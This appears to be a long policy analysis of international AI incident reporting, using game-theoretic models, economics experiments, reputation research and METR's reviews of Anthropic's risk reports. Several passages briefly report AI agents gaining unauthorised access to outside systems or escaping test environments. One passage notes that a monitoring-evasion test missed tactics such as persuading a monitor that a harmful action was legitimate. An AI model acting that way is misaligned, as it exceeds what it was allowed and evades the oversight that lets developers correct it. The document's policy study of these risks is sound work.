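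Governments fear FATF's list because few countries can manage without foreign banks. AI developers can more easily leave a market. In 2024 Meta withheld one of its models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, and its business continued. Most developers stay in the EU, which is a large market, but a smaller one would be easier to give up. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to control, since users can run a copy without buying anything from the developer. Insurers have leverage only over companies that need insurance, and the richest developers may be able to cover their own losses.

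The mechanism also depends on the enforcers having a reason to care whether the guidance is followed. Banks screen customers because regulators fine them if they don't. A hospital choosing an AI supplier will look at price and performance first, and may never ask how the supplier handled an incident in another country. Such a customer is unlikely to enforce the guidance unless a regulator requires it to or a standard contract includes a clause on it.

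Great powers are the hardest case, and the financial record gives little reason to expect that enforcement would work on them. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their analysis because of its size and other unusual features, so their estimate doesn't show what listing it would do. Morse counted at least 18 official US allies that FATF has put on its grey list. FATF has never grey-listed the United States itself, although Morse points out that people have hidden money there with the help of its laws on trusts and real estate. The list is enforced by banks in New York and London, which are not going to cut themselves off from their own economies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FATF barred it from leadership roles and in February 2023 suspended its membership, but did not at that point put it on either list.

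With AI, foreign regulators can at least reach a great power's companies, if not its government. A European fine could induce OpenAI to report an incident, but no comparable penalty could induce the Pentagon or the Chinese army to do so, and the AI Act exempts military and national security uses. The companies' home government may also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American technology companies, so a country that fines a developer for hiding an incident may face tariffs on its exports.

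## Whether reciprocity survives when one party hides an incident

Although a foreign regulator can fine OpenAI, nobody can fine the American or Chinese government for hiding an incident. Keohane (1986) pointed out in *Reciprocity in international relations* that states recognise no common government, so cooperation between them cannot depend on central enforcement and must be compatible with self-help. For incident reports, self-help means that a state that discovers a concealed incident has to respond on its own, most obviously by withholding its own reports.

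*The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (Axelrod, 1981) models cooperation without a central authority as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who defects today can lose the other's cooperation later. Downs and colleagues' tariff model works the same way. A model of incident reporting also has to allow for hidden incidents and false accusations.

### A reporting game between two states

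Suppose two states agree to report AI incidents to each other, and each gains *b* every year the exchange continues. A state that hides an incident gains an extra *g* that year, perhaps because one of its developers keeps a foreign contract. Its partner discovers the hidden incident with probability *q*. If a state has hidden nothing, its partner wrongly accuses it with probability *e* each year. Either a discovery or a false accusation ends the exchange permanently. A gain next year is worth *d* times the same gain today, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

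Let *V* be the value of the exchange to a state that is always honest. It gains *b* this year, and with probability 1 − *e* it is in the same position next year:

*V* = *b* + *d*(1 − *e*)*V*, so *V* = *b* / (1 − *d*(1 − *e*))

If the state hides one incident and is honest from then on, it gains *b* + *g* this year, and the exchange survives with probability 1 − *q*. Honesty is at least as good as hiding when

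*b* + *d*(1 − *e*)*V* ≥ *b* + *g* + *d*(1 − *q*)*V*

which simplifies to

*g* ≤ *d*(*q* − *e*)*V*

The left side is the gain from hiding. The right side is the expected loss from hiding, which raises the chance of losing the exchange from *e* to *q*. The exchange is worth *V* from next year on. Checking a single lapse is enough, since a state that can't gain by hiding once can't gain by hiding repeatedly. If every hidden incident is discovered and nobody makes a false accusation, the condition becomes *g* ≤ *bd*/(1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.95, *g* can be at most 19 times *b*, the same limit that Downs and colleagues' model gives for permanent punishment.

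The table shows how high *q* has to be when *b* is 1 and *g* is 2, which makes hiding an incident worth as much as two years of the partner's reports.

| Value of next year (*d*) | False accusations (*e*) | Value of the exchange (*V*) | Lowest *q* that keeps a state honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 6.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 5.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.5 | None |

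In the first row, the partner has to discover only 22% of hidden incidents, so reciprocity can work even if most hidden incidents stay hidden. A 5% risk of false accusation raises the figure to 37%, because a state that may lose the exchange even when it is honest has less to lose by hiding an incident.

In the last row, the government cares so little about later years that it would hide the incident even if discovery were certain. With these gains, honesty is possible only if *d* is at least two-thirds. A government might have a lower *d* if it expected to lose office soon, or if it thought that whoever led in AI two years from now would have no further use for a rival's warnings.

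Even 22% may be hard to reach. Australia's own systems did not detect the breach of its health portal, and an agent that misbehaves inside a developer's test network may leave no trace abroad. The threshold in the first row would also rise from 22% to 34% if hidden incidents came to light after five years instead of one.

### What an expert body can change

An expert body can improve the information a state uses to decide whether to end the exchange, but it can't make the state end it. Technical assessment raises *q*. For example, specialists who know how different models behave could examine the logs of an unexplained intrusion to work out which developer's agent was probably responsible. They could also publish methods that network operators everywhere could use to look for agents. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that the secretariats of international organisations can give all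 members unbiased information more or less equally. This matters when the accusation would otherwise come from a rival's intelligence service.

Clear definitions lower *e*, because an honest disagreement about what is reportable can look like concealment. In the case of the American test agent in the Chinese port, the American official would have known to call if the two states had shared a definition that included harmless intrusions. Beijing would have had less reason to feel deceived if the shared definition had excluded them.

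Lowering *e* can do more than raising *q* by the same amount. Suppose *d* is 0.9, *q* is 0.35 and *e* is 0.05. The expected loss from hiding is about 1.9, slightly less than the gain of 2, so the state hides the incident. Raising *q* by five percentage points increases the expected loss to 2.2, just enough to deter hiding. Removing the 5% risk of false accusation instead increases it to 3.2, because the exchange is then also likely to last longer. In this example, drafting definitions provides a larger safety margin than forensic work.

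The two probabilities also depend on how much evidence a government requires before it accuses its partner. Suppose a government that acts on suspicion catches 60% of hidden incidents but also wrongly accuses an honest partner in 20% of years. The partner's expected loss from hiding is then only 1.3. A government that waits for strong evidence might catch 30% and make a false accusation in 1% of years, and the expected loss would be 2.4. This second government catches half as many incidents but gives its partner a reason to be honest. An expert body could help by advising on what counts as strong evidence, or by reviewing the evidence before the accuser acts.

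Experts can also make reports more useful, which raises *b*. If *b* rose from 1 to 1.5, the threshold in the first row of the table would fall to 15%.

Expert panels have little influence on *g*, the gain from hiding an incident, or *d*, the weight a government gives to the future. A panel can promise to keep a report confidential, but it can't reduce the military value of a secret capability or the compensation a victim may claim, and it can't make a government care more about the next decade. Even skilled specialists can't raise *q*, the chance of detecting a hidden incident, much if a government refuses to let them see a developer's logs.

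Secrecy can hurt an honest government too. Keohane observed that governments whose decisions are closed to outsiders have trouble convincing partners that they are committed to an agreement. Partners allow for the risk of deception, as buyers do with a used car whose history they can't check. A closed government with nothing to hide may therefore face more false accusations than an open one.

### How to respond to a hidden incident

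In the cases so far, the state that discovers a hidden incident has ended the exchange for good. It could instead match the lapse once by withholding its own reports for a year, suspend the exchange for longer, or suspend only part of it. The next table compares these responses, again with *b* at 1, *g* at 2 and *d* at 0.9. Partial suspension here means that the two sides permanently stop sharing half of what they used to share, measured by value.

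| Response to a discovery or false accusation | Lowest *q* if *e* = 0 | Lowest *q* if *e* = 0.05 | Value to an honest state if *e* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the exchange for good | 0.22 | 0.37 | 6.9 |
| Stop for one year | None | None | 9.6 |
| Stop for six years | 0.47 | 0.62 | 8.3 |
| Withhold half for good | 0.44 | 0.69 | 8.4 |

Ending the exchange works at the lowest rate of detection, but two honest states would lose a useful arrangement the first time one of them made a mistake, and they might struggle to restart it. Keohane argued that international arrangements are much easier to maintain than to create, partly because officials who work together get used to exchanging information. He drew on a model of colluding firms in which communication that has collapsed revives only if conditions become much better than before.

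Matching a lapse once is close to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Keohane, citing Axelrod's simulation, concluded that tit for tat induces cooperation better than submissiveness does. But in this model the hider loses at most 0.9 from a one-year pause, so the pause can't deter a state that gains 2 from hiding an incident. It could deter smaller lapses, such as a late report on a minor fault.

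Matching is also awkward in practice. A government can raise a tariff at any time, but it can withhold a warning only when it has one to give. If State 2 has no incidents this year, State 1 may not notice that it is being punished.

Withholding a warning may also hurt people who had no part in hiding the original incident. Suppose Beijing hides an incident, and Washington responds by not telling Beijing that an agent has found a way into a common type of hospital software. Chinese patients could then suffer for their government's decision. If the agent spreads from those hospitals to a supplier in Vietnam, it also harms a country that hid nothing. It may even get back into American hospitals. Beijing can foresee this and may reasonably expect Washington to send the warning anyway, so the threat to withhold it isn't very convincing.

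This is a good argument for partial suspension. The states could keep sending urgent warnings but withhold things that mainly benefit the partner, such as detailed technical analyses, early access to test methods or places in joint exercises. The punishment would then fall more on the government that hid the incident. But it would also be milder, so it would work only if a higher share of hidden incidents were discovered. In the table, withholding half of the value doubles the necessary detection rate when nobody makes false accusations. If urgent warnings account for most of the value of the exchange, withholding the rest may not deter anyone.

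A state could also retaliate in another field. Keohane emphasised that governments deal with each other on many issues at once, so a government that breaks a rule on imports of nuts and bolts may find it harder to sell its semiconductors abroad. A tariff or a cancelled visit would not harm hospital patients, and could be large enough to outweigh *g*. But Keohane noted that states find retaliation costly and seldom carry it out. Starting a trade dispute over an incident would be risky when the evidence is uncertain, and the officials who run the incident channel would probably have no authority to start one.

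### When one side has little to trade

Both states in the model gain equally from the exchange, but the United States and China host most of the leading developers, and most other countries have few incidents of their own to report. Keohane described a similar problem with sharing research, in which weak states have "much to gain but little to give". Weak states are more eager to join than strong states, but the arrangement fails if the strong states stay out.

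Suppose a host state gains only 0.2 a year from a smaller partner's reports, while hiding an incident is still worth 2. With *d* at 0.9 and no false accusations, the exchange is worth 2 to the host state in total. Losing the exchange from next year on would take away only 1.8 of that, so the host state would hide the incident even if it were certain to be caught. The smaller state might value the exchange highly and never break it, but its honesty would not give the host state a reason to report.

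Smaller states could try to act as a group. If ten of them, each worth 0.2 a year to the host state, all stopped reporting when it hid an incident, the host state would lose 18 instead of 1.8, and they would need to discover only 11% of hidden incidents. But nine of them may not have been harmed. Keohane thought severe retaliation unlikely when a violation does little damage to any one country, even if the total damage is large.

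Countries with few incidents may also have something other than incident reports to offer. The owner of a damaged system has records of what an agent reached, which the developer may want, and a country can offer access to its market. Keohane's article on reciprocity distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which particular partners exchange things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which a state contributes to a group and expects the group to treat it well over time, without a matching return for each contribution. Diffuse reciprocity would suit countries with few incidents, but a host state has to believe that the group will eventually return its favours.

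Reciprocity should be more balanced between the United States and China, since each has developers whose failures the other would like to know about. But because they are rivals, each may also gain more by hiding an incident. If hiding an incident that revealed a military capability were worth 8 instead of 2, the threshold in the simplest case would rise from 22% to 89%.

### Cooperation when moves go wrong

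The model shows when honesty is in a party's interest, but people don't always act in their own interest. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session. In the main sessions, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew this, but saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one.

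A government is in a similar position when it finds out about an incident that its partner never reported. It sees the silence, but not whether the partner hid the incident or a ministry mislaid the file. (This differs a little from *e* in the model, where the accused state has done nothing wrong. In the experiment the partner really did lose out.)

When the computer reversed one move in eight, players cooperated in 49–61% of moves if the gains from cooperation were large enough to make it an equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone, and in 32% if they were not. Reversing one move in sixteen did not reduce cooperation, but reversing one in eight did. At the highest gains, players cooperated in 78% of moves without errors, 82% when one move in sixteen was reversed and 59% when one in eight was.

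Players also became more patient when they knew mistakes happened. When the gains from cooperation were highest, players whose partner defected after unbroken cooperation kept cooperating 42% of the time in games without errors, 77% with the lower error rate and 66% with the higher one. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

Fudenberg and colleagues used simulations to estimate what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies people actually used, and patient strategies did well. The table gives their results for the highest gains and the higher error rate.

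| Strategy | Expected points per game |
|---|---|
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 29.7 |
| Tit for tat | 29.0 |
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 21.0 |

The strategy of permanently ending cooperation did badly because accidents were so common. Each of the two players had one move in eight reversed, so at least one move was reversed in 23% of rounds. Tit for tat and the more patient strategy performed similarly, though errors can trap two tit-for-tat players in alternating retaliation.

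This result is a reason for governments to investigate a first lapse instead of ending the exchange at once. But a player could exploit this patience by defecting in every other round, which would never trigger a punishment that required two defections in a row. A strategy that opened with a defection and then played patiently would have earned 29.73 points, slightly more than any strategy in use, but nobody seems to have tried it. A ministry with months to study its partner's habits might well try it.

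Always defecting was the worst of these strategies, yet about 23% of players used it. Many hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to find out that it paid better. A government that has always kept its failures secret could make the same mistake. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records one successful replication of the experiment, from 2016.

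### Pledges, grades and recommendations

Expert bodies often ask states to set a goal, say what they will do and submit to a review. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether review without penalties makes people contribute more. They divided 195 students in Magdeburg into groups of five and gave each student 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100. Each student did best by keeping their chips, even though the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

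Each group chose a target, then its members made non-binding pledges and contributed in two stages. Some groups had no review. In the others, the students graded one another from 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

Review raised targets and pledges more clearly than contributions. Contributions increased most when the review came at the end. They were 19% higher than without review, and the average risk of the €20 loss fell from 84% to 62%. The difference could easily be due to chance, since one this large would appear about one time in nine even if review had no effect (*P* = 0.112). With only about ten groups for each version of the game, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. In every version, average contributions were lower than pledges, which were lower than targets. A government may similarly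 respond to a review of its incident reporting by promising more and then reporting about as much as before.

Groups did much worse when they had even a few uncooperative members. Barrett and Dannenberg counted students who contributed five or fewer chips in the first stage as free riders. The 11 most successful groups had an average of 0.09 free riders each, and the six groups that failed outright had 1.66. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a free rider contributes less to the total. But other students also cut their contributions in the second stage after seeing how little the free riders had given. If states behave like this, one government that plainly hides incidents could lead governments that would have reported honestly to report less.

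Recommendations may be more effective when people disagree about who should do what. Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks studied this in *The effect of recommended contributions in the voluntary provision of public goods*, using a game in which the group gets the shared benefit only if contributions reach a threshold. Recommending an amount to each player made success significantly more likely when players valued the benefit differently, but the effect was less clear when they valued it equally. Marks, Schansberg and Croson (1999), in *Using suggested contributions in fundraising for public good*, had also found suggestions ineffective among players with equal valuations. This is probably because players who value the benefit equally can see for themselves that an equal split is fair, while players who value it differently need someone to propose a division.

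This is mildly encouraging for expert bodies, because states value incident reports very differently. An expert body could, for example, recommend that host states send early warnings and that other states supply records from damaged systems. But a threshold brings the game closer to a coordination game, because a player gains by making the contribution that reaches the threshold. A government deciding whether to hide an embarrassing incident usually has no such incentive, and a recommendation that specifies its share doesn't give it one.

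### Students and states

The students who played at Harvard earned $22 on average for about 90 minutes and typically took 1.3 seconds to make a decision. They knew the payoffs and the error rate exactly, and nobody at home would blame them for a bad result. A government facing an AI incident, by contrast, may not know how much it would gain by staying silent or how likely the incident is to be discovered, and its ministries may disagree.

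States would not necessarily cooperate less. Fudenberg and colleagues prevented players from meeting the same partner again in a later game, whereas governments deal with one another for decades and on many subjects. The researchers also concluded that players' patience after a partner's defection was mostly strategic, because the amount of money a player gave away in a separate game did not predict it. A government without goodwill towards its partner could have the same reason to be patient.

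Barrett and Dannenberg warned that cooperation on climate change could be harder than in their experiment, since more than five countries have to take part and their pledges are difficult to compare. Incident reports are also difficult to compare when countries use different definitions. To get closer to real diplomacy, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, worked with associations whose members practise representing countries at the UN, though these participants still had no real country to answer to. Their results supported the idea that negotiations go better when they focus on one common commitment than when each country chooses its own. This favours a single reporting trigger for all countries.

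The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how often states will cooperate. They give reason to expect that ending an exchange after one apparent lapse will work badly when mistakes are common, but not that governments will cooperate 59% of the time. The experiments also provide little evidence about concealment, because a government that hides an incident is counting on others not finding out, and players in both the Harvard and Magdeburg experiments always found out what the others had done.

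## Whether reputation makes states and companies report

In the Harvard and Magdeburg experiments, only people in the same game could react to a player who failed to cooperate. Outside the laboratory, a developer that conceals a breach in Australia may later face stricter contract terms in Brazil, even though the breach did not harm Brazil. Reputation could therefore support expert guidance even when the victim has little it can withhold from the developer in response.

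### How others learn from past conduct

Guzman (2008), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that states value a reputation for obeying international law because it makes their promises credible. Other governments use a state's past behavior to estimate how likely it is to keep its next promise, and offer terms to match. For example, a government might give a state it trusts early access to test results but require one it distrusts to accept inspections first.

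In *How International Law Works*, Guzman assumes that states are selfish and have no particular attachment to law. Thompson's review of the book lists the three reasons such states still have for complying: reciprocity, retaliation and the need for a reputation that attracts future partners.

The theory is about legal commitments, so it applies less directly to advice. A government that never promised to use the OECD's form damages its reputation by ignoring it only if others expect careful governments to use it. A signatory of the Paris Call risks more damage to its reputation if it doesn't share alerts, because it promised, however loosely, to do so.

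In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) think the effects of reputation are weaker and more complicated than this. They think a broken agreement lowers expectations mainly for agreements that become more or less burdensome to comply with for similar reasons, and that the state values no more than the one it broke. All but the newest states therefore have several reputations. If Washington hid an AI incident to protect a company's contract, its allies might expect less candour about software vulnerabilities but still trust it to defend them in a war. Because there are few agreements on AI so far, a bad reputation confined to AI would do a government little harm.

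A developer may find it harder to keep separate reputations with different customers. A bank, a hospital and a defence ministry can all buy the same model from the same company, so each has reason to care how the company treated the others.

The legal scholar Rachel Brewster raised a different problem. The leader who damages a state's reputation may not be the one who suffers for it. A president in the last year of a term can hide an incident, avoid the immediate trouble, and leave a successor to deal with distrustful partners. Foreign governments might also blame the old president and give the new one a fresh start, in which case hardly anyone suffers. In the reporting game between two states, this would mean a lower *d*, the weight a government gives to next year.

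Leaders, however, have reputations of their own. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders acquire them through domestic choices, perhaps as much as through foreign policy. A leader who lets companies conceal incidents from the public at home might then seem less believable when speaking to Beijing. This extrapolates from their theory, which concerns what others expect of a leader in international crises.

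### The two signals in an incident report

A company that reports an incident shows that it is honest, but also that it failed. Readers of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could reasonably decide that the company is candid, careless or both. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for chemical and biological misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi also discusses an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

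Suppose the news of a failure costs a company *F* in lost business, and reporting it voluntarily earns back *H* in trust. If the company stays silent, outsiders discover the incident with probability *q*. It then loses *F* anyway, plus a further *C* for having hidden it. Reporting costs *F* − *H* and silence costs *q*(*F* + *C*) on average, so reporting is the better choice when

*q* ≥ (*F* − *H*) / (*F* + *C*)

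Below that level, the signal of failure outweighs the signal of honesty. The table gives some examples.

| Loss from the failure (*F*) | Trust earned by reporting (*H*) | Extra loss if caught hiding (*C*) | Lowest *q* at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15 | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 6% |

A minor failure is worth reporting even if discovery is unlikely. Whether a serious one is worth reporting depends largely on how angry customers would be about the concealment. *H* is probably small when a journalist already has the story, because a company that confesses the day before publication gets little credit. Countries that report disease outbreaks face the same trade-off when others respond with travel bans.

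### Why the first to report pays most

*F* also depends on what competitors disclose. Suppose three of four developers, including developer A, had a serious incident this year. Customers believe that half of all developers are careful, with a 20% chance of such an incident in a year, and half are careless, with a 60% chance. If only A reports, customers raise their estimate of the chance that A is careless from 50% to 75%. Their estimate for each of the others stays at 50%, so A looks worse than all three.

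If all four have to report, the other two with incidents also go to 75%, and the one without falls to 33%. A now looks worse than one competitor instead of three, although by a wider margin. Comparable reporting therefore helps a company whose failures are typical of the industry, but a company that is worse than the rest has a reason to oppose it because it would be hurt by the comparison.

Comparing reported incidents is fair only if everyone searches equally hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after finding four cases of its models gaining access to outside systems without permission. A developer that searched nothing could truthfully report that it knew of no incidents. On a common form, companies should therefore state how many records they examined, and how, as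 well as what they found.

Several companies can report together so that none faces the reputational risk of going first. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot exercise of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that agents used inside the four companies might act against their developers' wishes. The report covers a single month and is not a register of incidents, but it shows that competitors will sometimes agree to answer the same questions at the same time.

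### Whether ratings change what governments do

*Politics by Number* (2015), by Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, studies public ratings of states. Each year the US State Department publishes a report that sorts countries into tiers by their efforts against human trafficking. Tier 1 countries meet the minimum standards in American law, while Tier 3 countries neither meet them nor make significant efforts to do so. Since 2004 the report has also included a watch list just above Tier 3.

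The first report, in 2001, covered only 82 countries, and the State Department added many more over the following decade. Kelley and Simmons could therefore compare how soon countries made trafficking a crime, based on whether they were in the report and what rating they received. Countries in the report were more likely to pass such a law, and so were countries on the watch list.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to reputation. The United States can withhold some kinds of aid from Tier 3 countries, though the president may waive the penalty. Governments on the watch list are one step from Tier 3, so they may have acted to protect their aid. The result for simply appearing in the report is better evidence, because that carries no penalty. But even a country with a decent rating may have worried about a worse one next year. A UN protocol adopted in 2000 also required its members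 to criminalise trafficking, so many governments had another reason to legislate.

Like the research on financial blacklists, the study also measured laws rather than the amount of trafficking. For AI incidents, ratings would probably work best on the visible parts of reporting, such as whether a country has a contact point, a deadline and whistleblower protection.

The rater has to be credible as well. In 2015 Reuters reported that senior American diplomats had overruled the State Department's own trafficking experts on the ratings of several countries, including Malaysia and China. A panel of independent experts would be better protected against this, but a bad rating from it wouldn't put a country's American aid at risk.

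### Scores for AI developers

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. These included sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and encouraging outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies against the commitments, using what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

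These scores measure public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would get a zero. They are also a limited measure of incident reporting, because a company could meet much of the commitment on sharing information by joining an industry forum. Outsiders can see who has joined but not whether a member told the others about its worst failure.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. No company got more than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The July 2025 edition found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so after journalists had exposed restrictive clauses in its agreements with departing staff. Bad publicity seems to have made the company more open in that case, but a policy is much less awkward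 to publish than an incident.

Some companies say they give up business for a good reputation. In an exchange reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed safety measures that had lost the company business. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for everyone. Nathan Calvin, the critic he was answering, had listed criticisms of Anthropic, including its decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Customers and officials would have to weigh both lists, and they may reach different conclusions.

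### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR can assess companies in more depth than a scorecard can because developers show it internal documents. It has no legal power over them and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), takes no payment for its work, though companies give it access to their models. In 2026 it published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews cover possible dangers rather than particular incidents, but they are a good test of what outside experts can get a company to admit.

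METR (2026) criticised how Anthropic's February report treated automated research, because the company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt with misalignment, the possibility that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It was based only on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

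METR's reviewers were quite critical of Anthropic's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. One of Anthropic's tests measured how well a model could evade monitoring, but missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. The public report also left out examples of worrying behaviour and the monitors' responses to it. After reading these in the internal report, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

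METR got much more access for its November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, it received internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

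This access revealed a gap between the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa writes, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. It concluded overall that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

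The public could check little of this. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive.

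thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration already. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's criticism may have contributed. But McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood, and American law punishes companies that mislead investors, so it would be wrong to credit reputation alone.

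In September, SE Gyges had rejected the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges praised METR for disclosing this but then used it as evidence against METR, which is what a company thinking of reporting an incident fears.

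In the later reviews, METR found serious faults and published them, which answers part of the criticism but not the point about authority. Under terms announced on 15 October, six METR employees get roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gives up its veto. Anthropic can still remove information in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them, although METR may say publicly how much access it really got. 春夏冬 notes that readers would have to learn of a suppressed finding from such a statement. A developer with more to hide could also choose not to invite reviewers.

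Preparing for an outside review can also turn up incidents. Anthropic found the fourth of its unauthorised intrusions, which its earlier search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. In terms of the model, inviting METR raised *q*.

### Legal reasons for silence

Companies also give legal reasons for not sharing incidents with each other. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organisations. The experts ranked better systems for sharing information and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness, presumably because they did not think the problem would be cheap to solve.

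Liability is the most serious obstacle to reporting, and a company's lawyers may advise it not to write a frank account of what went wrong. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the report in court, and the company could still be held liable if they proved the same facts from logs and witnesses. If the law also barred the logs from court, victims could lose their only evidence.

Competition law is a weaker excuse. It worries companies because regulators are suspicious when rivals exchange information, and an agreement among developers to delay their next models would be risky. But telling a rival how an agent escaped its test environment is very different from discussing prices or release dates. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The next year Congress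 passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protected companies from lawsuits and competition claims when they shared such information under its rules. The law's definitions would probably cover the method an agent used to break in, but they might not cover an explanation of why the model tried to break in, which other developers may need more.

Contracts can make almost any information confidential. A developer may have promised confidentiality to the customer whose system failed or to the firm that built the test. Even under METR's new terms, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. An expert body would be well suited to drafting a standard exception for incident reports, which future contracts could include. Parties would need to renegotiate old contracts unless a law overrode them.

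Legal protection would help most when legal costs are a large part of *F*. If lawsuits account for 4 of the 10 units lost in the first row of the table, and a company that reports promptly is spared them, the lowest *q* at which reporting is worthwhile falls from 36% to 20%. The other 6 units are lost customers and contracts, which legal protection cannot restore.

A national law also protects a report only within that country. Congress could keep a developer's report out of American courts, but it couldn't stop an Australian prosecutor from using a copy sent to Canberra. For the reports that matter most to other countries, the affected state would have to offer the protection itself, before it knew what the company had done.

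## Whether states follow expert advice in disease outbreaks

Governments have tried to offer this kind of protection for disease outbreaks. When a state reports a dangerous outbreak under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, usually advises other states not to close their borders. If they all followed that advice, a health minister would have much less to fear from reporting honestly. The current Regulations took effect in 2007, and several large outbreaks have since tested both the duty to report and the advice to other states.

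### A binding duty and non-binding advice

The duty to report binds every WHO member that does not opt out of the Regulations, as Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026) explains.

Other states mostly receive advice, rather than binding rules, on how to respond to an outbreak. The WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts then advises on temporary recommendations, such as screening departing travellers or keeping borders open. These recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and states may lawfully ignore them.

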